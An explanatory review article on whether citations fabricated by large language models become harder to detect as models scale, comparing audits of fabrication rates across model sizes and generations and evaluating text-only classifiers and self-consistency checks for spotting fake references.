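# Whether fabricated citations get harder to detect as language models scale

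## What a fabricated citation is, and what "harder to detect" means

A fabricated citation is a reference to a work that does not exist. Referencing mistakes used to be mostly misspelt names and wrong years. Fabricated citations are a newer problem, and they have multiplied with the spread of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. When asked for sources, these programs may give a perfectly formatted author, title, journal and year for an article that does not exist. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that there were 146,932 fabricated citations in 2025 alone. Aaron Tay, head of data services at Singapore Management University's library, describes that estimate as conservative.

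Larger and newer models may well invent references less often, but that is a separate question from whether people and programs can still catch the ones that remain. "Harder to detect" can mean that a fake looks more convincing, that more fakes get past a reader, or that each one takes more work to find, and none of these implies the others.

### The kinds of bad citation

The examples in this table are made up. The last four are based on a real paper, "Attention Is All You Need", which Ashish Vaswani and seven co-authors presented at NeurIPS in 2017. NeurIPS and ICML are both large machine-learning conferences.

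| Kind | Example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly invented, crude | John Doe and Jane Smith, "A Novel Approach", 2030 | A glance |
| Wholly invented, plausible | L. Harwood and P. Osei, "Sparse Gating for Long-Range Sequence Models", ICML 2019 | One lookup if its identifier leads nowhere; otherwise several searches, all empty |
| Chimera (real parts, no real whole) | Vaswani and co-authors, "Translation Without Alignment", NeurIPS 2018 | A comparison of the title with what these authors published |
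| Near miss | Vaswani and co-authors, "Attention Is All You Want", NeurIPS 2017 | A word-by-word comparison of titles |
| Real work, wrong details | Vaswani and co-authors, "Attention Is All You Need", ICML 2016 | A comparison of each field with the official record |
| Unsupported citation | The correct reference, attached to the claim that larger models invent fewer sources | Reading the paper |

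Everything above the last row concerns metadata, the fields that describe a reference: title, authors, venue, year, and identifiers such as a DOI (the permanent code that publishers assign to an article). An unsupported citation has correct metadata. A database match shows that the paper exists, as Tay points out, but not whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

Chimeras can be very convincing. *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, a feature in *Nature* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), examines one that credits an article on single-session mental health interventions to Schleider, Abel and Weisz in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. The first author does publish on that subject, and the other two have written papers with her. The volume number fits the year, and the page range fits the volume. The DOI begins as that journal's DOIs do, but it leads to no publication.

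Proving that such an article does not exist takes longer than confirming one that does. In the manual procedure that Naddaf and Quill set out, a checker tries the link or DOI, then searches the web, then goes through the archive of the cited journal. The checker can stop as soon as the article turns up, but has to complete every step when the citation is fake. Even then, 13 of the 100 most suspicious publications that *Nature*'s reporters checked by hand remained unclear, partly because they cited regional journals in languages other than English. A failed database search is even weaker evidence of fabrication. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of the computing education literature, found 239 references whose titles matched nothing in the database Semantic Scholar, but treated them only as possible fabrications because indexing gaps and odd formatting produce the same result.

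The effort needed to check a fake citation is different from how easily it fools a reader, which seems to be why two published schemes rank the kinds of fake differently. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a benchmark for checkers (programs that judge whether a citation is real or correct), sorts bad citations by the effort a human needs to detect them. Placeholder names and dead DOIs are in the easy tier, chimeras are in the middle tier, and near misses (the one in the table is their example) and realistic inventions are in the hard tier. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) rates total fabrication "easy", though its example uses the placeholder names John Smith and Jane Doe. It rates a reference "very hard" if the link opens a real but unrelated paper, because a reader who clicks sees an article and stops checking. *HALLMARK* puts this kind in the middle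 tier, since comparing the two titles exposes it. Ansari's ratings are one author's judgement and were not tested on readers. Of 72 published fakes that Kim and colleagues classified, 40 were realistic inventions, 8 were chimeras and 5 were near misses.

Many sources use the term "hallucinated citation", but they disagree about what it covers. *Testing Our Foundations* counts a reference only if it contains "verifiably fabricated bibliographic information" and repeated manual searches find no matching publication. *CiteAudit* (2026), another benchmark, also counts a real paper listed under the wrong venue. Tay regards a slightly wrong year as a defect of the source database.

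The choice of definition affects which citations count as fabricated. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) scores each reference against databases out of 100, with 60 points for title similarity and 20 each for authors and year, and treats 80 or more as a confirmed match. The nonexistent "Attention Is All You Want", cited with the authors and year of "Attention Is All You Need", would pass as real with exactly 80 points, because the titles share four of their six distinct words and so earn 40 of the 60 title points. A correct title with the wrong authors and year gets 60 and counts as hallucinated, although the work exists. Kim and colleagues found that reclassifying real works with wrong details was enough on its own to change which checker ranked first.

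### Why models write them, and three senses of scale

A language model learns by predicting how text continues. Reference lists follow a very regular pattern of surnames, a year, a title in the vocabulary of the field, and a journal that prints such titles. A model can learn this pattern thoroughly but remember only some of the entries, and when it doesn't remember an entry, it can still continue the text by following the pattern. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three models, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each model gave a different title that was credible for a computer scientist but wrong. They argue that training on text leaves errors wherever the truth follows no learnable pattern. Later training does little to remove these errors, they argue, because most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so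 a guess can only help the score.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a lower limit on how often a model invents arbitrary facts. If a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text, it will invent facts of a given type at a rate at least close to the share of them that appear there exactly once. References may be an exception, because most publications appear many times, on CVs, institutional pages and indexes. Kalai and Vempala therefore see no statistical reason that a model must invent them. They suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, because the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned, have to encode much more than article titles.

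On that account, a bigger model should invent fewer references. It should also know more precisely who writes about what and where they publish, which would make its remaining guesses better. The second prediction is an inference from the theory, and neither paper tests it.

A model may also learn a fake citation from an existing paper. Ansari found one of the fakes he examined in the reference list of an earlier preprint, which suggests that the model learned it there. Such a fake is harder to check because a web search may turn up the title in someone else's bibliography.

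"Scale" can mean more parameters within one model family, as between Meta's Llama 4 Scout and the larger Llama 4 Maverick, or a newer generation, as between Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5. In a newer generation, the training data, method and cutoff (the date after which the model has seen no training data) may also change. Naser compared the two separately and found that larger models within a family invented less, while newer generations did not reliably do so.

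The third sense is the addition of search tools, which let a model look a reference up. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, asked three search-equipped models for the references of 931 existing papers. The errors were in the fields of the references. Sometimes the author, title and venue were all wrong because the model had substituted a different entry, and sometimes a single field was wrong. Scoring the answers takes care because a preprint and its journal version have different, equally valid references.

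### Measuring detection

The detection rate is the share of bad citations that a person or checker flags; some papers call it recall. The false-positive rate is the share of good citations wrongly flagged. Neither depends on how common bad citations are, which makes both suitable for comparing checkers. A reader facing a list of flags needs a different number, precision: the share of flags that point to a citation that really is bad. Precision depends on the base rate, the share of bad citations among all those checked:

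precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

Suppose a checker catches 90% of fabricated citations and wrongly flags 10% of real ones. If 20 in 1,000 citations are fabricated, it flags 18 of those and 98 real ones, so someone has to check between six and seven flags for each fabrication found. (Kim and colleagues get a similar figure for the best independent checker they tested at this base rate.) If models improve until only 5 in 1,000 are fabricated, the same checker produces 23 flags for each fabrication found. Finding each one then takes more than three times as much checking, even though the fabrications are no more convincing.

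Studies of classifiers often report the AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random fabricated citation as more suspect than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC does not depend on the threshold for flagging a citation, so it is a poor guide to how many flagged citations someone would have to check.

How many fakes reach the reader undetected depends on three quantities:

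fakes that slip through = citations written × share fabricated × (1 − detection rate)

Published comparisons tend to report the middle term, but the first can outweigh it. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared older and newer open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 90 research-level mathematics problems without internet access. A small model extracted everything resembling a reference from the models' written reasoning, and an agent then searched the web for each source.

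| Older → newer model | References per response | Share judged fake | Fakes per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 → V4-Pro | 4.9 → 57.8 | 10.2% → 20.1% | 0.5 → 11.6 |
| Kimi K2 → K2.6 | 1.9 → 60.0 | 5.3% → 13.8% | 0.1 → 8.3 |
| Qwen3 30B → Qwen3.5 35B | 6.5 → 36.7 | 21.5% → 21.0% | 1.4 → 7.7 |
| Qwen3 235B → Qwen3.5 397B | 20.3 → 32.7 | 22.2% → 14.7% | 4.5 → 4.8 |

In the last row, the share falls by a third but the count still rises slightly. *ResearchMath-14K* conjectures that this happens because recent training rewards models for citing what they retrieve, and they keep citing when they have no search tool. The count covers mentions within mathematical working, many of them looser than a bibliography entry, and an automatic judge labelled them.

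The first term can also shrink. In Naser's audit, GPT-5-mini wrote 3,555 citations, while the older GPT-4o-mini wrote 7,824 in response to the same prompts. Naser also found no formal citations in 3,030 answers to questions that did not ask for any, which seems inconsistent with the mathematics result. However, his parser for those answers was deliberately strict. It required at least two features, such as a journal name and an author-year pair, so it would have missed a phrase like "a paper by Anderson".

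### A change of mix and a change of skill

The detection rate can also mislead, because it averages over easy and hard fakes. Suppose Model A makes 50 fakes per 100 citations, 40 of them crude and 10 plausible, while Model B makes 12, 2 of them crude and 10 plausible. The plausible share is 20% for Model A and 83% for Model B, but only because Model B makes fewer crude fakes, since both make the same number of plausible ones.

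If a reader who catches 90% of crude fakes and 30% of plausible ones checks both lists, the reader catches 39 of Model A's 50 fakes, a detection rate of 78%, and misses 11. The reader catches about 5 of Model B's 12, a rate of 40%, and misses about 7. A study that reported only the two detection rates would seem to show fakes growing much harder to catch, but each kind is exactly as hard to catch as before, and the reader misses fewer in total. The rate falls because of a change of mix. A change of skill would mean that the plausible fakes themselves had improved, so that the same reader caught, say, 10% of them instead of 30%. The reader would then miss about 9 of Model B's fakes, still fewer than Model A's 11. But if Model B wrote three times as many citations with no gain in skill, the reader would miss about 22.

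So the worry about scale contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. The average fake is more convincing. This holds for Model B through mix alone, and only detection rates within a single kind of fake can show whether skill has changed as well.
2. Models produce more convincing fakes in total. This is false for Model B at equal length and true once it writes three times as much, so a test needs counts as well as shares.
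3. Checking costs more per fake found. A reader who goes through all 100 citations finds a fake in every two or three from Model A and in about every 21 from Model B. The measure here is flags, lookups or minutes per real find, and it can worsen even while models improve.

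## How many citations ten models invented, and of what kind

An early comparison of two model generations suggested that the problem might mostly go away on its own. Walters and Wilder (2023) reported it in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*. In April 2023, weeks after GPT-4 was released, they asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short literature reviews on 42 topics of the kind first-year students get, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge. They searched by hand for all 636 works the reviews cited. GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its citations and GPT-4 18%. GPT-4 also cited nearly twice as many works per review, so fabrications per review fell less steeply, from about 2.9 to 1.8.

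Walters and Wilder counted a work as real if its title and authors at least nearly matched an actual publication. Among references to real works, they found substantive errors in 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's, mostly in years, volumes and page numbers. Counting both these and the fabrications, GPT-4 produced almost as many faulty references per review as GPT-3.5 (about 3.7 versus 3.9), but fabrications made up only about 48% of them, compared with 74% for GPT-3.5. We would expect this pattern if better models still make errors, but smaller ones. If it held in general, the errors of the best models would be mostly small distortions of real references, which are easy to overlook.

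### Ten models on the same prompts

Naser's audit is large enough to test that idea, covering ten models and 101 topics in structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedicine, and language processing and AI. None of the models could search. For each topic, one prompt asked for the most important and influential papers and another for significant advances from 2020 to 2025, and each model answered each prompt three times. The instructions were to cite only papers the model was confident existed and to list at least eight, so a model with fewer than eight such papers couldn't follow both.

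A program extracted 69,557 citations from the answers and looked each one up in the databases Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. A score of 80 or more on the 100-point match scale described earlier is a confirmed match, and 65 to 79 is a "probable" one. The headline hallucination rates include every citation that scored below 80, even the probable matches. The last column of this table is calculated from the paper's counts at the two thresholds.

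| Model | Citations | Below 80 (headline rate) | Below 65 | Share of headline errors that stay below 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% | 82% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3,293 | 23.3% | 17.8% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8,471 | 28.9% | 14.0% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 33.5% | 11.8% | 35% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% | 37% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 47.2% | 23.8% | 50% |
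| Mistral Small 3 | 7,976 | 48.3% | 18.1% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% | 39% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8,952 | 49.4% | 18.0% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% | 40% |

In both pairs of models from the same generation, the larger model has the lower headline rate: 33.5% for Llama 4 Maverick against 49.4% for Scout, and 11.4% for GPT-5-mini against 23.3% for GPT-5-nano. Two more pairs compare generations, with mixed results. The rate falls from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, but rises from 48.8% for Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5. Naser offers several explanations for the rise, including training for caution that doesn't carry over to citing and training data with less academic metadata, but has no way to choose between them.

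All four differences keep their direction at the looser threshold, but the most striking one shrinks considerably. The figure drops from 16.7% for GPT-4o-mini to 9.3% for GPT-5-mini, a fall of less than half. Two pairs of each kind are also very few to base a general rule on.

### What the headline rates count

To check the pipeline, Naser drew 75 citations from each band of the match score and had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, search the web for them. It found all 75 of the confirmed matches, 71 of the 75 probable matches (scores of 65 to 79), and 8 of the 75 that scored below 65. Probable matches made up 58.3% of the citations counted as hallucinated in the headline rates, so most of the "hallucinated" citations were real works with errors in the reference. If the sampled proportions held throughout, about 17% of all the citations would refer to works that don't exist, compared with the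 headline figure of 41.7%. This estimate is rough because the samples are small, they pool ten models, and no person checked GPT-4.1-mini's results.

A second problem pushes the other way. Prompts for recent work produced a hallucination rate of 74.1% and prompts for seminal work 55.0%, and every model did worse on recent work. Yet the overall rate is 41.7%, lower than both. That can only happen if the total includes citations from some other kind of prompt. The paper's appendix describes one, in which models received a list of candidate papers and picked five. (It also shows that the control prompt, which yielded no citations, told the models not to cite. The zero therefore says little about what they do unasked.)

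Picking references from a list is much easier than remembering them. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models chose references from records they had been shown, and no model invented more than 1.2% of its references. GPT-5 mini invented 0.22% and Haiku 4.5 0.36%. The list prompts therefore probably lower every model's rate in Naser's table relative to its rate from memory, especially for a model that writes few citations from memory. GPT-5-mini wrote fewer than half as many citations overall as GPT-4o-mini, and the list prompts may account for part of its apparent improvement. Naser doesn't report how many citations each kind of prompt produced, so we can't tell how much.

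*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used a different set-up from Naser's, and its rates differ for models that both studies tested. It asked 13 models for references in 40 fields of computer science, always requesting a fixed number (10, 20 or 30) and never supplying a list to choose from. It counted a citation as invalid if it found no title at least 90% similar. Manual checks confirmed 392 of 400 sampled invalid citations and all 400 sampled valid ones. The share of invalid citations ranged from 14.23% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 94.93% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. For the full-size GPT-5 it was 50.92%, far above the 11.4% that Naser reports for a smaller version of the model. Llama 4 Maverick's rate was also higher than in Naser's study (45.84% against 33.5%), but DeepSeek-V3.1's was lower than the 28.9% Naser found.

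The choice of fields must explain some of this. In Naser's audit, the headline rate ran from 26.6% in language processing and AI to 50.1% in structural engineering. Xu and colleagues found an even wider spread within computer science, from 28.80% in computational linguistics to 80.19% in digital libraries. I would therefore not compare rates across studies. Comparisons within a study are safer, and comparisons of the kinds of error a model makes are safer still.

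### Do the errors drift towards near misses?

When the threshold drops from 80 to 65, about 37% of GPT-4o-mini's headline errors remain unmatched, compared with about 82% of GPT-5-mini's. If errors moved closer to real works as models improved, that share should have fallen. Citations in the probable band fell from 2,237 to 75, while those below 65 fell from 1,305 to 331. GPT-5-mini had nearly stopped garbling real works, and most of its remaining errors were references with no close counterpart. Dilution by the list prompts shouldn't affect this result much, because papers copied from a list contribute few errors of any kind.

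The share barely changed in the other pairs: 39% for Haiku 3.5 and 40% for Haiku 4.5; 36% for Scout and 35% for Maverick; 77% for GPT-5-nano and 82% for GPT-5-mini. So no pair in Naser's data really supports a drift towards near misses, and the pair that improved most contradicts it.

Walters and Wilder saw the opposite shift from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but they checked volumes, page numbers and publishers, which don't count toward Naser's score. A reference with the correct title but the wrong pages would be confirmed under Naser's score and faulty under theirs. A more recent test that also covers individual fields fits Naser's OpenAI result better. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models (2026)* found nearly equal shares of verifiable references for Claude Opus 4.6 (77.6%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (76.6%). But Opus 4.6, the newer model and from a larger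 tier, got every field right in 54.6% of its responses, compared with 19.9% for Sonnet 4.5. By subtraction, real works with wrong details made up about 23% of responses for Opus 4.6 and 57% for Sonnet 4.5. The improvement was nearly all in the details of real references, and the share of references that could not be verified barely changed.

Naser's pipeline records the closest fakes, such as "Attention Is All You Want", as real, so a shift towards such fakes would look like an improvement. All 75 confirmed matches in his validation sample were real, which limits the problem, but fakes could still make up as much as about 4% of all confirmed matches.

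Naser's names for the kinds of error need similar care, because they refer to bands of the score. He calls 31% of the headline errors near misses (50 to 64 points), 4.7% distant chimeras (30 to 49) and 6.0% fabrications (below 30). But a correct title with the wrong authors and year scores 60, and a plausible invention scores 50 if it shares two-thirds of its title words with an equally long real title from the same year. Both count as near misses, though only the first refers to a real work. The distant band is the one that sets the newer OpenAI models apart, with 37% of GPT-5-mini's errors and 29% of GPT-5-nano's, against 1–3% for nearly every other model. A wholly invented title with a real author team and year would score 40, so some of the errors in this band may well be chimeras in the ordinary sense.

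A program that matches titles should flag errors like GPT-5-mini's more easily than those like GPT-4o-mini's, because GPT-5-mini's resemble nothing in the database. A person may take longer to identify them, since only a complete search can show that a work doesn't exist. None of these studies measured whether such errors are also more convincing to readers.

### Why the remaining errors gather on recent and little-cited works

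A model is more likely to reproduce a text that appears many times in its training data, and a highly cited paper appears in thousands of reference lists. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) used citation counts as a proxy for that repetition. Niimi asked GPT-4.1, without search, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 pointed to a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no paper.

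For the papers that existed, he measured how similar the model's version was to the true record. Similarity rose with the logarithm of a paper's citation count (correlation 0.75). Each tenfold increase in citations added about 0.2 to the similarity score, where 1 means identical. Recall began to improve markedly around 90 citations, and beyond about 1,200 the model reproduced records almost word for word.

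Models get titles and first authors right at lower citation counts, but need many more repetitions to get venues, volumes and page numbers right. This plausibly explains the different kinds of bad citation. Models cite well-known papers correctly, but give moderately known ones the right title and the wrong journal or pages. With even less information, they combine parts of several records. For example, GPT-4.1 gave Niimi a marketing article called "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", with surnames from one real study, the start of the title from a second and the journal from a third.

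A model that has learned more of the literature should get more of these works right, and its remaining errors should involve works with fewer citations. This is an inference, because Niimi tested only one model on 100 references, which can't show how the thresholds change with scale.

A model can also reduce its fabrications more easily, by citing only famous papers. The confirmed references in Naser's audit had a median of 1,036 citations for GPT-5-mini and 743 for GPT-4o-mini. For Haiku 4.5 the median was 362, half that of Haiku 3.5. Some of the fall in fabrication in one family and the rise in the other could reflect how readily each model cites obscure papers, rather than how much it knows. Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) found the same preference for famous papers at a much larger scale in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*,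 where they had GPT-4o suggest 274,951 references for 10,000 published papers. Only about 43% matched a record in their database, by a deliberately strict comparison. Of those, roughly 90% were in the top tenth of their field and year by citations, and over 60% were in the top hundredth.

Recent papers have had little time to collect citations, and the newest appeared after the training cutoff. Algaba and colleagues found that the references that existed had the same median year as those human authors had chosen, while the nonexistent ones skewed recent. In the benchmark by Xu and colleagues, 27.61% of the citations dated 2000 were invalid, and the share climbed steadily to 98.75% for those dated 2025. All 13 models came out between December 2024 and September 2025, so their training data can have included very little work from 2025, but a cutoff can't explain the climb through the earlier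 years. Models also invent the dates, so the result partly reflects a tendency to give made-up papers a recent year.

Asking for more references has a similar effect, because the well-known ones run out. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* tested ChatGPT-5 on cardiology and found no invented references in lists of up to ten. In longer lists, the model invented ten references (17%), all after the eleventh reference and nine of them on a broad, emerging topic.

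Fabricated citations are concentrated among recent and obscure works, which databases are also most likely to lack. A failed lookup is strong evidence of fabrication for a famous paper from 2005, but much weaker evidence for a conference paper from last spring. If an even larger share of better models' fabricated citations are to recent or obscure works, lookups will be conclusive in fewer cases, even though the citations look no different.

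### Newer models

Naser tested mostly the smaller models in each family, including GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano but not GPT-5, and Haiku but not Sonnet or Opus. He also left out models built specifically for reasoning, and warns that his conclusions don't apply to frontier models. Several medical studies from 2026 tested larger models, but with much smaller samples.

Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, tested three models in March 2026 with search switched off. They asked each model for ten references from 2020 or later on each of ten topics in neurocritical care. Two specialists checked all 300 references without knowing which model had written each one.

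| Model | Fabricated | Any error, including fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 27% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8% | 23% |
| Grok-4 (xAI) | 50% | 73% |

GPT-5.3, the newest of the three, ranked second in error rate. Fabrications made up 39% of its faulty references, 35% of DeepSeek-V3's and 68% of Grok-4's, so the share of fabrications doesn't follow the error rate in any simple way either. The prompt asked only for recent work in a specialised field, where the models' memory should be weakest.

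A missing identifier was a partial warning sign. Of the fabricated references, 54.1% had no DOI or PubMed number, compared with 14.1% of the fully accurate ones. But DeepSeek-V3 supplied an identifier with all eight of its fabrications, and three fabricated references across the study had identifiers that resolved to real publications.

Some newer models decline to give references, which changes what a fabrication rate means. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2* (Uçar, Bostan and colleagues, 2026) tested the three chatbots on 20 patient questions about a skin disease, then had them list the external references they had used. Search was off, so they had used none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 14 of the 20 questions. ChatGPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 gave references every time, and their fabrication rates per question ranged from 18.2%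 to 50.0% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

In the 26-model biomedical test, Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the time. Counting every response, its fabrication rate was 10.2%, the lowest of any model, but 21.3% of the references it did give were fabricated. Sonnet 4.5, which almost never declined, fabricated 13.0%. Opus 4.8 was therefore less accurate than Sonnet 4.5 when it did answer, though one would expect the opposite from a model that declines when unsure. Size still matters a great deal among the smallest models. The smallest Mistral model in the test, Ministral 3B, fabricated 98.4% of its references, and OpenAI's two open-weight models fabricated 78.6% and 89.2%.

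With web search available, fabrication is rarer but wrong details remain common. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) classed 7.13% of 2,736 references on orthopaedic guidelines as fabricated, a category that included works missing from PubMed. Only 49.34% were correct in every field. Some titles blended two similarly named studies, and some PubMed numbers were off by a single digit. In physics, *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) found that 3% of 641 references from mid-2025 models were fabricated and 64% had wrong details. One of those models was a research tool that searches. Both studies resemble the drift that Walters and Wilder saw, but here the cause may be searching rather than better memory.

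No published study seems to have measured how many scholarly references GPT-6, Claude 5 or Gemini 4 models invent. *NitiBench+ (2026)* comes closest, with a test of Thai law that counted citations to sections of statutes that don't exist. Working from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, and Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra invented 0.2% of the sections they cited, while the open-weight GLM 5.3 Flash invented 14.9%.

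The best models' rates are remarkably low, and I expect some of the improvement to carry over to scholarly references. But a country's statutes are easier to memorize, because they are a small, fixed collection that other legal texts cite constantly. A wrong section number also passes as long as the law has a section with that number, whereas a made-up article title would be counted as an invention.

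## Telling fabricated from real citations by their text alone

Naser used the citations in his audit to build a program that tries to distinguish fabricated citations from real ones by their text alone, without checking a database. He then compared its performance across all ten models. This seems to be the most direct measurement so far of whether some models' fabrications look more real than others'.

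### A classifier with no database

The program describes each citation with 27 features of its title, authors, year, journal name and DOI. These include the title's length, whether the title contains a colon or begins with "Toward", the number of authors, the number of characters in their names, and whether the author list contains "et al." Naser trained three standard types of classifier to predict from these features which citations his database search had confirmed. The best one, which combines many small decision trees, had an AUC of 0.876 and labelled 79% of the citations correctly, compared with 58% for calling every citation real.

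No single feature separates unconfirmed citations from confirmed ones well. The most useful was the year, which gave an AUC of only 0.619 on its own. Unconfirmed citations were about a year more recent on average and had slightly fewer authors (1.81 against 2.07). "Et al." appeared in 5% of them and in 22% of the confirmed ones. A simpler classifier that gives each feature a fixed weight reached an AUC of 0.726, so much of the best classifier's advantage comes from combinations of features that a person couldn't apply by eye.

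Fabrications from a better model could plausibly lack these clues. Inventing one or two surnames is easier than inventing a believable team, but a model that has learned who works with whom can supply the whole team, as in the fake psychology article that *Nature* examined. "Et al." is a formatting choice that a developer or a user's prompt can change. The year should stay useful for longer, since fabrications are concentrated among recent works, but it helps little when nearly everything in a reference list is recent.

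The "et al." clue may also be partly an artefact of the experiment. Naser asked for all authors' names in his recall prompts, but in his list prompts he supplied author names for the model to copy. If some of the supplied names ended in "et al.", the clue would mostly show that a citation came from a list, and nearly all citations copied from a list are real. That would raise the AUC even if real and fabricated citations looked the same when a model wrote them from memory.

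### Each model held out in turn

In practice, a classifier will be used on citations from models that were not in its training data. Naser therefore trained the classifier on citations from nine models and tested it on those from the tenth, repeating this for each model. The average AUC was 0.834. A lower AUC means a model's bad citations are harder to tell from its good ones. The table shows the two pairs of models that differ in generation and the two that differ in size.

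| What changes | From | To | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer generation | GPT-4o-mini: 0.916 | GPT-5-mini: 0.888 | −0.028 |
| Newer generation | Claude Haiku 3.5: 0.893 | Claude Haiku 4.5: 0.739 | −0.154 |
| Larger model | Llama 4 Scout: 0.882 | Llama 4 Maverick: 0.836 | −0.046 |
| Larger model | GPT-5-nano: 0.761 | GPT-5-mini: 0.888 | +0.127 |

The other three models were Mistral Small 3 (0.883), DeepSeek-V3.1 (0.866) and Kimi K2.5 (0.672).

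Fabricated citations from both newer models are harder for the classifier to detect than those from their predecessors, though only Haiku 4.5's are much harder. Size shows no consistent effect, since the larger model is harder in one pair and easier in the other. Both AUCs would fall a quarter of the time by chance even if model generation made no difference, so the pairs alone are weak evidence. Comparing all ten models gives slightly more support for a generation effect, with an average AUC of 0.785 for the five released since August 2025 and 0.882 for the five older ones. But GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 are within the range of the older models, so the gap comes almost entirely from Kimi K2.5, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-nano.

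Models that make fewer errors don't seem to make more convincing ones. The rank correlation between the headline error rates and the AUCs is only about −0.08. GPT-5-mini had the lowest error rate and the third-highest AUC.

However, the classifier learned to recognize unconfirmed citations, most of which refer to real works, so these figures don't measure the detection of fabrications alone. The mix also differs between models. GPT-4o-mini mostly garbled real works and GPT-5-mini mostly did not, so their AUCs measure partly different tasks, and the small drop between them is weak evidence about realism. The other three comparisons are sounder because the mixes are nearly the same within each pair.

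The labels also depend on the text itself. If the authors and year are right, one wrong word gives a four-word title a score of 76, which counts as hallucinated, but gives a ten-word title 89, which counts as real. A classifier can therefore match the labels better by treating short titles as more suspect, without getting any better at telling whether the works exist.

Unfamiliar style could explain some of the low scores. A classifier may do badly on a held-out model because that model writes citations in its own way, even if its fakes are no more realistic. The two largest losses Naser reports came from leaving Kimi K2.5 out of the training data, which lowered AUC by 0.135, and leaving out GPT-5-nano, which lowered it by 0.091. Training on Haiku 4.5's citations could therefore have raised its AUC by at most 0.091, to 0.83. That is still well below Haiku 3.5's 0.893, so unfamiliar style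 explains at most part of the drop between the two models.

The rest could still come from Haiku 4.5's real citations rather than its fakes, because the AUC also falls when a model's real citations look more like fakes. Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 have the two lowest AUCs and cited the least famous real works. Real references to such works may share features with fakes, such as a recent year. GPT-5-nano doesn't fit this explanation, since it cited the most famous real works.

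How often a flag is right depends on the base rate as well as the AUC. Average precision, which summarizes how often flags are right across all thresholds, was 0.707 for GPT-5-mini and 0.764 for Haiku 4.5. It was higher for Haiku 4.5, even though the classifier separated GPT-5-mini's citations much better, because more than half of Haiku 4.5's citations were unconfirmed. Naser suggests using the classifier as a first filter and estimates that it would avoid 40–60% of database lookups. But he trained and tested it only on model-written citations, and a typical manuscript also contains references that people chose, formatted in the journal's style.

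### Asking the model about its own references

Another check, which needs neither a database nor training data, is to ask the model more about the work it has cited. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* on three OpenAI models, including GPT-4, and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. Each model generated 1,000 titles on 200 computer science topics. The researchers labelled a title as real if a web search found it word for word, and these labels matched human experts' judgments on at least 99 of 100 sampled titles.

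They then asked each model in three separate sessions who had written the work, and had the same model rate how much the answers overlapped. A model that has memorized a real paper's authors should name the same people each time. For an invented title, it has to make up new names in each session, so the answers will tend to differ. The researchers compared this method with asking ten times whether the work exists. In their example, a model confirms every time that "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" exists, but names different authors in different sessions. They found that the models, including GPT-4, often gave inconsistent authors for invented references and correct authors for real ones.

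Checking whether a model names the same authors each time it is asked about a paper can misclassify both real and fabricated citations. A model may remember an obscure paper's title but not its authors, which makes the paper look invented. It may also have learned a fabricated citation from an existing reference list and name the same authors every time. The check could become less reliable as models improve, because a model that knows more precisely who writes about a topic should guess the same few names more often. No one seems to have tested this by repeating the experiment on recent models.

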